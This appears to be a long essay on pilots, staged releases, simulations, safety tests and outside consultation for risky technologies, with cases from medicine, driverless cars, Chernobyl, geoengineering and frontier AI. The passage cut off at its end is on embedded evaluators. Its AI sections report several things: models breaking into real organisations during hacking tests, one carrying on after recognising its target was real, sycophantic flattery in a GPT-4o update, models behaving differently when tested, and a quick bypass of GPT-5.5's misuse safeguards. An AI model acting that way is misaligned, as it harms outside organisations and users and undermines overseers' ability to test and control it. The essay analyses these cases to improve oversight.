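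On 19 July, the company sent out a pattern that needed a specific value in the 21st field. Its automatic checker approved the file because it was also written as if Falcon supplied 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the value that wasn't there, Windows crashed. The file crashed more than 8.5 million computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Some crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the affected type of system back online.

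CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists a test in March, trust in the automatic checker and the success of earlier patterns as the reasons for sending the file. None of the earlier successes had used the faulty part, so relying on them was much the same mistake as counting safe shuttle flights without looking at the temperature.

A staged release would have been well suited to catching this fault, because the crashes were immediate and obvious and affected a large share of the machines that received the file. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 0.1% of those machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly 8,500 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these files to one group of machines at a time, with a waiting period between groups, and lets customers choose when to accept them. It also tests every field with a specific value and has added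 a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its data.

Staging leaves customers in the last ring waiting longest for protection against a new attack. The company also faced possible legal claims, so it had reason to stress an unlucky combination of technical errors in its account of the outage. But the account is detailed, and in it the company acknowledges that it had no staged release for these files.

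### Harms that are rare or slow

A pilot with no accidents is weak evidence about rare harms. If 3,000 people use a product and none is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 0.1%, by the same 3/n rule that applied to the shuttle. If a billion people then used the product, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million people harmed. A trial of 3,000 people also has about a 74% chance of missing a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000.

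Even when a rare harm appears, researchers may not be able to tell it from bad luck. In 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, and a few had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, but unvaccinated infants occasionally develop it too. Once the vaccine was in wide use, reports from doctors revealed that it caused the obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. The makers of the next two such vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

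A larger trial won't reveal a harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. Attarwala describes fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and initial examinations found no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed liver damage. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients still developed severe damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they had liver transplants.

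The trial had a usable stopping point, and the researchers acted on the first clear warning. By then it was too late, probably because the drug had already built up in the patients' DNA. When researchers later tested the drug on infected woodchucks, the animals seemed well for eight weeks and began to show injuries from week 12.

Developers can't make up for a short trial by adding people. Watching 1,000 people for three months gives the same total observation time as watching 250 people for a year, but only the second trial could reveal a harm that takes six months to appear. Frontier AI changes every few months, so a developer may have replaced the product before a year-long trial ends.

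### When the full programme is not the one in the pilot

Expanding a programme often changes who runs it as well as how many people it reaches. Trials run by charities in Kenya and India had found that extra teachers on short contracts improved pupils' test scores, and the Kenyan government planned to hire 18,000 of them. *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Tessa Bold and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same results. The researchers randomly assigned schools to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one through the government, or none.

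Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, a useful gain, but didn't rise in the government's schools. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues found more support for the explanation that officials and the teachers' union had opposed the government's programme. This opposition led to delays, and teachers also understood the same contract differently when the government offered it.

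Random assignment makes the gap itself quite convincing. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign political opposition. Still, the earlier trials had evidently tested the charities' management along with the teachers. An AI company may have the same problem if its own engineers run a pilot and ordinary customers then run the product.

People may also find new uses for a product once it is cheap and common. Karpf's *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* gives the example of Apple's AirTag, a small tracker that people attach to their keys. Some men hid AirTags in women's bags so they could follow the women. The trackers worked as intended, so a pilot with people looking for their own keys would probably have revealed no problem. Apple later added alerts about unknown trackers, but Karpf thinks the misuse was foreseeable.

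Karpf is more worried about technology that doesn't work as well as its makers claim but becomes part of important services anyway. Pilots should be better at catching this kind of failure, provided they compare the new system with the old one. He argues that an automated system should at least make fewer errors than the system it replaces. To check this, a pilot's organisers have to measure the old system's errors too, which people often forget to do.

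### Good technologies that fail small trials

A pilot can also lead people to wrongly reject a technology. In *When Tech Incrementalism Fails*, Minton (2026) imagines an 18th-century factory with 16 handlooms. Its cautious owner replaces four with one steam loom. The weavers don't know how to run it, the noise disturbs everyone else, and the coal dirties the cloth. Output falls and costs rise, so the owner goes back to handlooms. He has learned that a steam loom doesn't fit his existing factory, but very little about a factory designed around steam.

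This is a parable, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. The economic historian Paul David described something similar in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). When American factories adopted electricity, many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

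Minton suggests that an established company build a separate new operation instead of adding the technology to the old one. The new operation can still be a staged test if it is small. The owner in the parable could have built one small steam-powered workshop with its own trained staff and coal store. But this works only for technologies that can operate at a small scale, which is one reason Collingridge distrusted those that can't.

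Trials can also be too small to reliably detect a real effect. Suppose a drug would cut deaths among patients from 10% to 8%. With 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo, researchers would have less than a one in ten chance of getting a statistically significant result. They would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have a four in five chance. A company that ran only the smaller trial would probably abandon a drug that could save many lives.

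Even a disastrous trial may not settle whether a technology is any good. After the disastrous TGN1412 trial, researchers eventually developed a laboratory test that predicted how people would react to the antibody, and by 2014 the drug was back in human trials at much lower doses.

### Staged releases of AI models

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI withheld the full version at first because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had begun to build similar models.

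OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size rather than by the number of people who could use it. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take any of them back. Experience with the smaller versions was also only indirect evidence about the full one. That mattered less with GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless, than it would with a model that can break into computers.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted all of them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the restriction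 sounded necessary.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the first partners, the security industry and the US government. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. On 6 October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

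The 10,000 flaws found are good evidence that the model helps defenders, and they suggest how much it could help an attacker. But they aren't evidence that wider access is safe. The first partners wanted to protect their own software, so their experience could reveal little about how criminals would use the model or whether its safeguards would stop them. If the main purpose was to give defenders a head start, the number of flaws they had repaired matters more than the number they had found.

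OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra much faster. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company as saying that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI still limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

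Most of the evidence for this release came from before the first stage. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had run additional evaluations, which led it to rate Astra's hacking abilities as critical, and had strengthened the model's protections. A few days with the first customers could add only a little to that evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face until a week after it happened. If a fault in Astra took as long to notice, a first stage of a few days would end before anyone knew about it. OpenAI has since added more monitoring, which may shorten that delay.

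Test results may also be misleading because AI models may behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, did well in a trial because the trial measured the wrong thing. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

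Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial against the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had no figure to weigh against the favourable ones. It released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

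The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. Complaints soon spread, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The correction was quick by most standards, but a very large number of people had already used the faulty version.

A bigger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because many people enjoy flattery. The update had also used ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal, and OpenAI thought this had weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. In effect, the company had partly trained the model to please users and then tested whether it pleased them. The expert testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, but nobody had decided beforehand how much their doubts should count.

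OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and other results looked good. It also planned to test directly for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early and give feedback. OpenAI wrote this account itself, but it is unusually candid about a decision the company could have blamed entirely on its tests.

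### A checklist for a pilot that can fail informatively

Since a trial is worth little unless somebody acts on a bad result, the organisers of a pilot should be able to answer these questions in writing before it starts:

1. What is the rarest harm that the pilot needs to detect? To rule out a harm that affects more than 1 user in 10,000, with 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 users who come to no harm.
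2. How long could the harm take to appear, and how long would it then take someone to notice? The wait before the next stage should be longer than both together.
3. Does the pilot use every part of the system that the full version will use, under the conditions it will meet and with the people who will run it?
4. What would get worse if the technology were harmful but popular? Someone should measure that separately from how much users like it.
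5. What is the comparison? The organisers need to know how often the same harm occurs without the technology.
6. Which results will stop the project, which will allow it to widen, and who makes that decision? Doubts from expert testers need a place in the rule even if nobody can put a number on them.
7. How quickly can the organisers withdraw the technology, and what harm would continue after they had done so?
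8. If the pilot fails, how will they tell whether the technology was at fault or only the way they tried it? They may need a second pilot with a different set-up before they give up on the idea.

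## What can simulation and rehearsal show, and when is the test itself a hazard?

Pilot projects are a poor way to study rare or deadly events, because the organisers have to wait for one to happen to somebody. In a simulation, the developers of a driverless car can make a child run into the road ten thousand times, varying the speed and the light each time, to find out when the car would hit her. They can also repeat exactly the same case after they change the software, which they could never do on a real street.

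The results are useful only if the simulation behaves enough like the real world, and developers have to check that separately.

### How developers validate a simulation

Validation means comparing a simulation with reality. For a driverless car, engineers can do this in several ways:

- They perform a manoeuvre with a real car on a closed track, repeat it in the simulator and compare the results, such as the stopping distance.
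- They replay a recorded road trip and check that the simulated car steers and brakes as the real one did.
- They predict something they did not use to build the simulator, such as how often the cars will brake hard in a new city, and then wait for the answer.

A successful prediction is the most convincing evidence that a simulator is accurate, because engineers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces almost any set of old recordings. Recorded drivers also can't react to changes in a replay. If new software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the driver behind keeps moving as recorded and may pass straight through the simulated car. Developers therefore have to simulate other people's behaviour as well, which is much harder to validate than a simulation of the brakes.

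Even a well-validated simulator can't reveal the effect of something its builders left out. A car's overall crash rate depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how likely the car is to crash in it. Suppose a simulator covers the situations found in 99.9% of real miles, and the car has one serious crash per 10 million miles in them. In the remaining 0.1% of miles, it has one per 10,000. The real rate is then

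0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 2 per 10 million miles,

which is twice what the simulator suggests. Another billion simulated miles would make the wrong figure more precise.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision, so the car tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Such an event is easy to leave out of a simulation, and engineers who simulated only the moments before a crash would have missed this fault.

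Other faults appear only when many cars are on the road together. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human first. So many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars blocked the streets while they waited. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not have shown this backlog.

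### Simulated miles and real ones

Driverless cars are probably still the best field for judging simulation, because Waymo has now driven far enough on real roads for a comparison. In 2020 it reported 15 billion simulated miles and 20 million on public roads, a ratio of 750 to 1. Since then it has said only that it has simulated billions of miles. It reports 220.6 million real miles driven without a human driver through March 2026.

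In 2021, Waymo researchers also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that had happened around Chandler, Arizona, over a decade, none involving Waymo's cars, and simulated them with the company's software in place of a driver. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided the crash in 32 of 39. Waymo's cars would have had to drive for many years to meet that many deadly situations by chance. But the reconstructions relied on crash records, and Waymo was testing its own product.

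The results from real roads are also very good. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided as well as the percentages, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many crashes there were:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
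|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 48 | About 3 | 94% fewer |
| Airbag opened | About 373 | About 67 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | About 862 | About 155 | 82% fewer |

Three crashes is a small number to base a percentage on. If the human figure is exactly right, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction in serious crashes between roughly 82% and 99%, which is still a large improvement. But the record can't yet show much about deaths. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

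The human figure is an estimate too, because drivers don't report many of their minor crashes. Waymo (2023) accepted that a fair comparison has to allow for this underreporting, and for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. In their first million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had two collisions serious enough that people would typically report them to the police.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at IIHS, an outside institute funded by American car insurers, reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those over about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. The researchers concluded that this was a lower rate than people's.

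All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. We can't tell from it how much simulation contributed, because Waymo also used test tracks, human safety drivers and a gradual expansion from city to city.

### Rehearsing an emergency around a table

People can also rehearse for an emergency in a tabletop exercise. Those who would handle the emergency talk through an imaginary one together, while an organiser tells them bit by bit what has happened. RAND's *Tabletop Exercises for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness in Local Public Health Agencies* (2006) offers health agencies a template they can adapt for training, evaluating their plans and building relationships with other organisations. These exercises are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion about who is in charge.

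Rehearsal doesn't fix the confusion it exposes. In 2019 the US government and 12 states rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Officials found that they didn't agree on which agency would lead the response, and that the country would run short of protective equipment. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, before the government had solved either problem.

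Exercises, like computer simulations, test only the scenarios their planners choose. Britain had rehearsed mostly for influenza pandemics, and in 2024 its public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### Does a premortem improve a plan by 30%?

Advocates of the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed, often cite a figure of 30%. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He attributed this to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the claim.

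The 1989 paper doesn't support that claim. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, some described as certain and others as merely possible. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people gave about 30% more reasons when the event was certain, but that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. If someone lists 13 reasons instead of 10, the extra three may be real dangers or just guesses.

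Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

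That is useful, since overconfidence is a large part of the problem. But the students never had to manage a real outbreak, so the experiment could not show whether their lower confidence was more accurate or their revised plans were better. Klein had also invented the method he was helping to test. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports an experiment in which 53 students evaluated a plan for responding to a security breach. A premortem again lowered confidence, compared with imagining success or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group.

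Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored the answers. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the serious problems that the original project team had missed. There can't have been many more than 20 teams, so the experiment is worth repeating with a larger group.

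*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure, as a premortem requires, made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals working on personal tasks, so engineering teams may behave differently. A team could guard against this by writing down, next to each cause, what it will change and who will do it.

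### The safety test at Chernobyl

Simulations and premortems are mostly harmless even when they are wrong, but tests on real equipment can cause harm. On the night of 25 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine began a test meant to make it safer. If the station lost outside power, the backup generators would need up to a minute to take over, and engineers wanted to know whether a still-spinning turbine could power the cooling pumps in the meantime.

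The operators at Chernobyl had planned to run a safety test in the afternoon, but the regional grid needed the electricity, and a delay of about nine hours left the test to a night shift with little preparation. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of power. Power fell almost to zero, and the operators went ahead even though they could raise it only to about 200. They had also disabled several protections, including one that would have shut down the reactor as the test began. When they pressed the shutdown button, a design flaw in the control rods briefly made the reaction stronger, and the reactor exploded.

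Soviet officials at first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. In 1992 an international advisory group put much more weight on the reactor's design, and noted that Soviet specialists had known about the flaw in the control rods since 1983. The planners had also treated the test as an electrical matter, so nuclear safety experts never properly reviewed it. When the reactor's power collapsed, that was an obvious point to stop the test, but nobody did.

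### AI tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack.

OpenAI had meant its test environment to be isolated. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Cyprus Mail reports that neither company knew this at first. Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the test. OpenAI later paused some training and strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

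OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic sees suspicious records and halts its hacking tests |
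| 24 July | It identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It tells the public |

Anthropic had believed that its models had no internet access, and had told them so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that they did have access, because of what the company called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic described the incidents as an operational failure rather than evidence that the models were pursuing their own aims. It promised closer monitoring of test records, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its partners' systems.

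Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. Nearly all of the delay in correction, about three months for the earliest incident, came before anyone noticed. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed either. This source of outside feedback was fragile, because Anthropic might not have started its review when it did if Hugging Face had also missed its intrusion.

The incidents were also hard to find by spot checks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding a break-in.

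Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company. It blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave the model internet access during testing by Irregular, which Anthropic had also used as a testing partner. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Google may have had reasons to wait roughly four months, such as an unfinished investigation, but outsiders have little reason to assume there is nothing more to find when a company discloses incidents only after a journalist asks. According to Cyprus Mail, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more attacks that September, including six on one day, after several news reports about unauthorised activity.

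The companies still had good reason to run the tests, because a developer needs to know, before releasing a model, whether it can break into companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their first incidents within days of discovering them. But each company was relying on a barrier that it had not checked well enough.

### When a test needs its own stopping points

Driverless-car software can't hit anyone in a simulator because it controls only a simulated car, but an AI model in a hacking test gives real commands. If the barrier around the test environment fails, those commands can reach a real company instead of a practice target, and the test becomes a deployment that nobody approved.

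If the test environment is completely artificial, testers might learn little about what the model would do in the real world. But the more realistic they make it, the harder it is for the model to tell a practice target from a real one. Anthropic's models did not reliably stop by themselves even when they could tell the difference. One abandoned its attack after concluding that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, but another carried on after recognising that its target was probably real.

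The number of tests also matters. If a barrier fails independently in 1 of every 100,000 runs, a company that does 141,006 runs has about a 76% chance of at least one failure. In practice failures cluster, because one wrong setting can affect many runs, so a company could have a long clean record and then several incidents in a week.

A test therefore needs much the same protection as a real release if the system could act on the outside world when the barrier fails and the damage would be hard to undo. For a hacking test, that could mean:

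1. Before the test, someone who didn't build the environment tries to reach the internet from inside it.
2. The test stops automatically if the model contacts any system that isn't on an approved list.
3. A named person can end the test without having to show that the danger is real, and any change to the plan, such as a late start or a disabled protection, means that someone must approve it again.
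4. Software searches the records of every run the same day, because spot checks will miss rare break-ins.
5. The company commits beforehand to a deadline for telling any organisation it has harmed.

These precautions take time, and they would be excessive for a model that can only answer questions in text. They are easier to justify when a developer is testing a model because it may be able to break into computer systems.

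Hiring an outside company to run the test doesn't take care of the first item. Irregular was an outside company, and problems with internet access during its tests led to incidents at two labs. The person who checks the barrier should be independent of both the lab and the company running the test, and should be paid the same whether or not the barrier holds.

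## Does consulting outsiders change what developers do?

Consulting outsiders sometimes changes what developers do, mostly when the outsiders have seen the evidence and the developer has to answer them before going ahead. Many consultations don't meet both conditions. In frontier AI, outside testers have gotten developers to fix faults, but none is publicly known to have stopped a release.

### What is the consultation for?

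Developers may consult outsiders to find facts that insiders lack, to let the people who would bear a risk weigh it, or to have someone check a claim. These purposes call for different people and different arrangements:

| Purpose | Whom to ask | Latest useful moment | What they need to see | What the developer owes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing facts | People who know the conditions of use | Before the design is fixed | The plans, in plain language | A test of what they report, or a reason for ignoring it |
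| Weighing the risks | People who could be harmed | Before anyone commits to a site or a date | The benefits, dangers and alternatives | A decision that can still be no |
| Checking claims | Independent experts | Before a decision that rests on the claim | Raw data, staff and the final version | A written reply to each finding |

Local people may know things that experts miss. After the Chernobyl accident, rain left radioactive caesium on hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, and in June 1986 the government restricted sheep sales there. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, because caesium soon binds to clay soils. But the hills were acid peat, where plants keep absorbing it, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne described in *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* (1996) how scientists penned sheep on treated plots. Farmers warned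 that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later gave up the experiment for much the same reason.

Deciding whether to accept a risk is different from estimating it, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to accept the danger. Consultation on that decision can include the people whom, as Jasanoff complained, formal risk assessment excludes. An auditor can estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, but has no right to accept that risk on the public's behalf.

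### SPICE: a hose, a balloon and some water

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles released in the stratosphere. British research councils funded the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE) from 2010. Its engineers planned to test the equipment outdoors by flying a balloon 1 km above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pumping about 150 litres of water up a hose. The water was very unlikely to hurt anyone, but a full-scale version would spray particles from about 20 km up.

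The research councils made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel. In June 2011, the panel judged the project against five criteria:

1. The team has identified the risks of the test and can manage them.
2. The test complies with regulations.
3. The team explains clearly what the project is and what it is for.
4. The team has described possible uses and effects of the technology and will keep reviewing them.
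5. The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think.

The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the rest. In September the research councils postponed the test for six months. Around the same time, the campaign group ETC and dozens of other organisations called on the government to cancel it, because they saw even a harmless test as a step towards using geoengineering.

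In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the balloon test. His main reasons were that there were no agreed rules for such experiments and that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on related technology, a possible conflict of interest. Laboratory work and computer modelling continued. The review had delayed the test and probably gave the patent problem time to become known, but the panel had not recommended cancellation.

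Members of the public were less hostile than the campaigners. In discussion workshops that Nick Pidgeon and colleagues ran for *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013), almost all participants were willing to consider letting the SPICE test go ahead as research, though very few were fully comfortable with the technology itself. A developer who had heard only from organised groups would have missed this distinction.

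Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, used SPICE to work out four things that they think researchers should do:

- Anticipation: ask early what the work could lead to. The SPICE team had to consider what the hose was for as well as whether the balloon might fall.
- Reflexivity: examine their own assumptions and interests. An engineer could see the test as a plumbing problem while a campaigner saw an attempt to control the climate, and the patent gave some people a financial interest too.
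- Inclusion: bring other people into the discussion, as the public workshops did.
- Responsiveness: be able to change course because of what they learn, as the research councils did when they postponed the test.

They wanted researchers to do all four together, since a team that listens well but can't change its plans has gained little. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) notes that they had worked alongside the project and that Macnaghten had chaired the review panel, so they weren't neutral judges of how well it worked. The framework also doesn't specify whose opposition should stop a project, or how much opposition is enough.

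### SCoPEx: the people near the launch site

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have gone further than SPICE. Its researchers wanted to release up to about 2 kg of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, roughly 20 km up and measure how the particles behaved. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, after the team had been planning the experiment for several years.

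The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. In February the Saami Council, which represents Sámi people in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in a letter asking for its cancellation. They complained that the researchers had not opened a dialogue with the Sámi or the Swedish public, and that the committee had no member from Sweden. But they objected mainly to solar geoengineering as a whole, partly because it could cause rapid warming if someone started it and later had to stop.

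At the end of March, the committee recommended postponing the flight until Harvard had consulted people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew at about the same time. SCoPEx never flew, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the project's lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing it.

The objections clearly helped stop the 2021 flight, but it is less certain that they ended the project three years later. Keutsch said that he wanted to turn to other research, and his colleague David Keith had moved to another university. The committee never ruled on the particle release itself. Harvard had consulted the people near the launch site so late that they could do little except object. If it had asked before choosing Kiruna, it might have heard the same objections, but it could have answered them or gone elsewhere.

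### A village that agreed to modified mosquitoes

Target Malaria, a non-profit research group, planned its work in Burkina Faso in stages. It would first release sterile genetically modified male mosquitoes, then modified males whose offspring would be mostly male. It hoped eventually to use a gene drive, an inherited change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all offspring receive it. Of the three stages, only the gene drive might be irreversible.

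Residents cannot individually opt out of a mosquito release where they live, so the researchers sought the agreement of the whole village of Bana. They also asked for individual consent from people who took part directly, for example by letting them collect mosquitoes at home. They spent several years explaining the project in the village and took residents to see the laboratory. The national biosafety agency approved the release in 2018.

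On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 modified males, along with ordinary ones for comparison. *Mark-Release-Recapture Experiment in Burkina Faso* (Franck Adama Yao and colleagues, 2022) found that the modified males survived less well and travelled less far. Campaigners disputed how well people had understood the project, and some people in nearby villages said they had not been properly informed.

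In August 2025 the researchers released their second type of mosquito in another village. Within two weeks, the national government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country. The project had needed the villagers' agreement, but that agreement did not bind the government, which had come to power in a coup after the first release. A developer may need consent from several groups, and any of them may later withdraw it.

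Residents' questions can also improve the science. Before a trial in Queensland, Australia, researchers had to address residents' worry that mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at spreading dengue, might infect the people they bit. In *Assessing Key Safety Concerns of a Wolbachia-Based Strategy*, Jean Popovici and colleagues (2010) tested the blood of volunteers bitten by these mosquitoes and found no sign of infection. Releases began in 2011, and dengue later fell sharply in the region.

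### Outside tests before an AI release

Governments and non-profits test some AI models before they are released to the public. Early arrangements were informal, and METR denied that its work on GPT-4 amounted to an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's earlier statement that, to make a reliable judgement, it would need to test the final version of the model and train it further itself.

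OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and discovered the danger only after further analysis, which is a good reason to give testers time. OpenAI says that working with CAISI and UK AISI improved its security. But in this case CAISI tested a system that was already in public use.

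In April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also had no obligation to follow the institute's advice. The test apparently led OpenAI to change the product, but the public had to rely on the company's claim that the change worked.

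### Evaluators who work inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

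Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

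OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come mainly from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and, for OpenAI, from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

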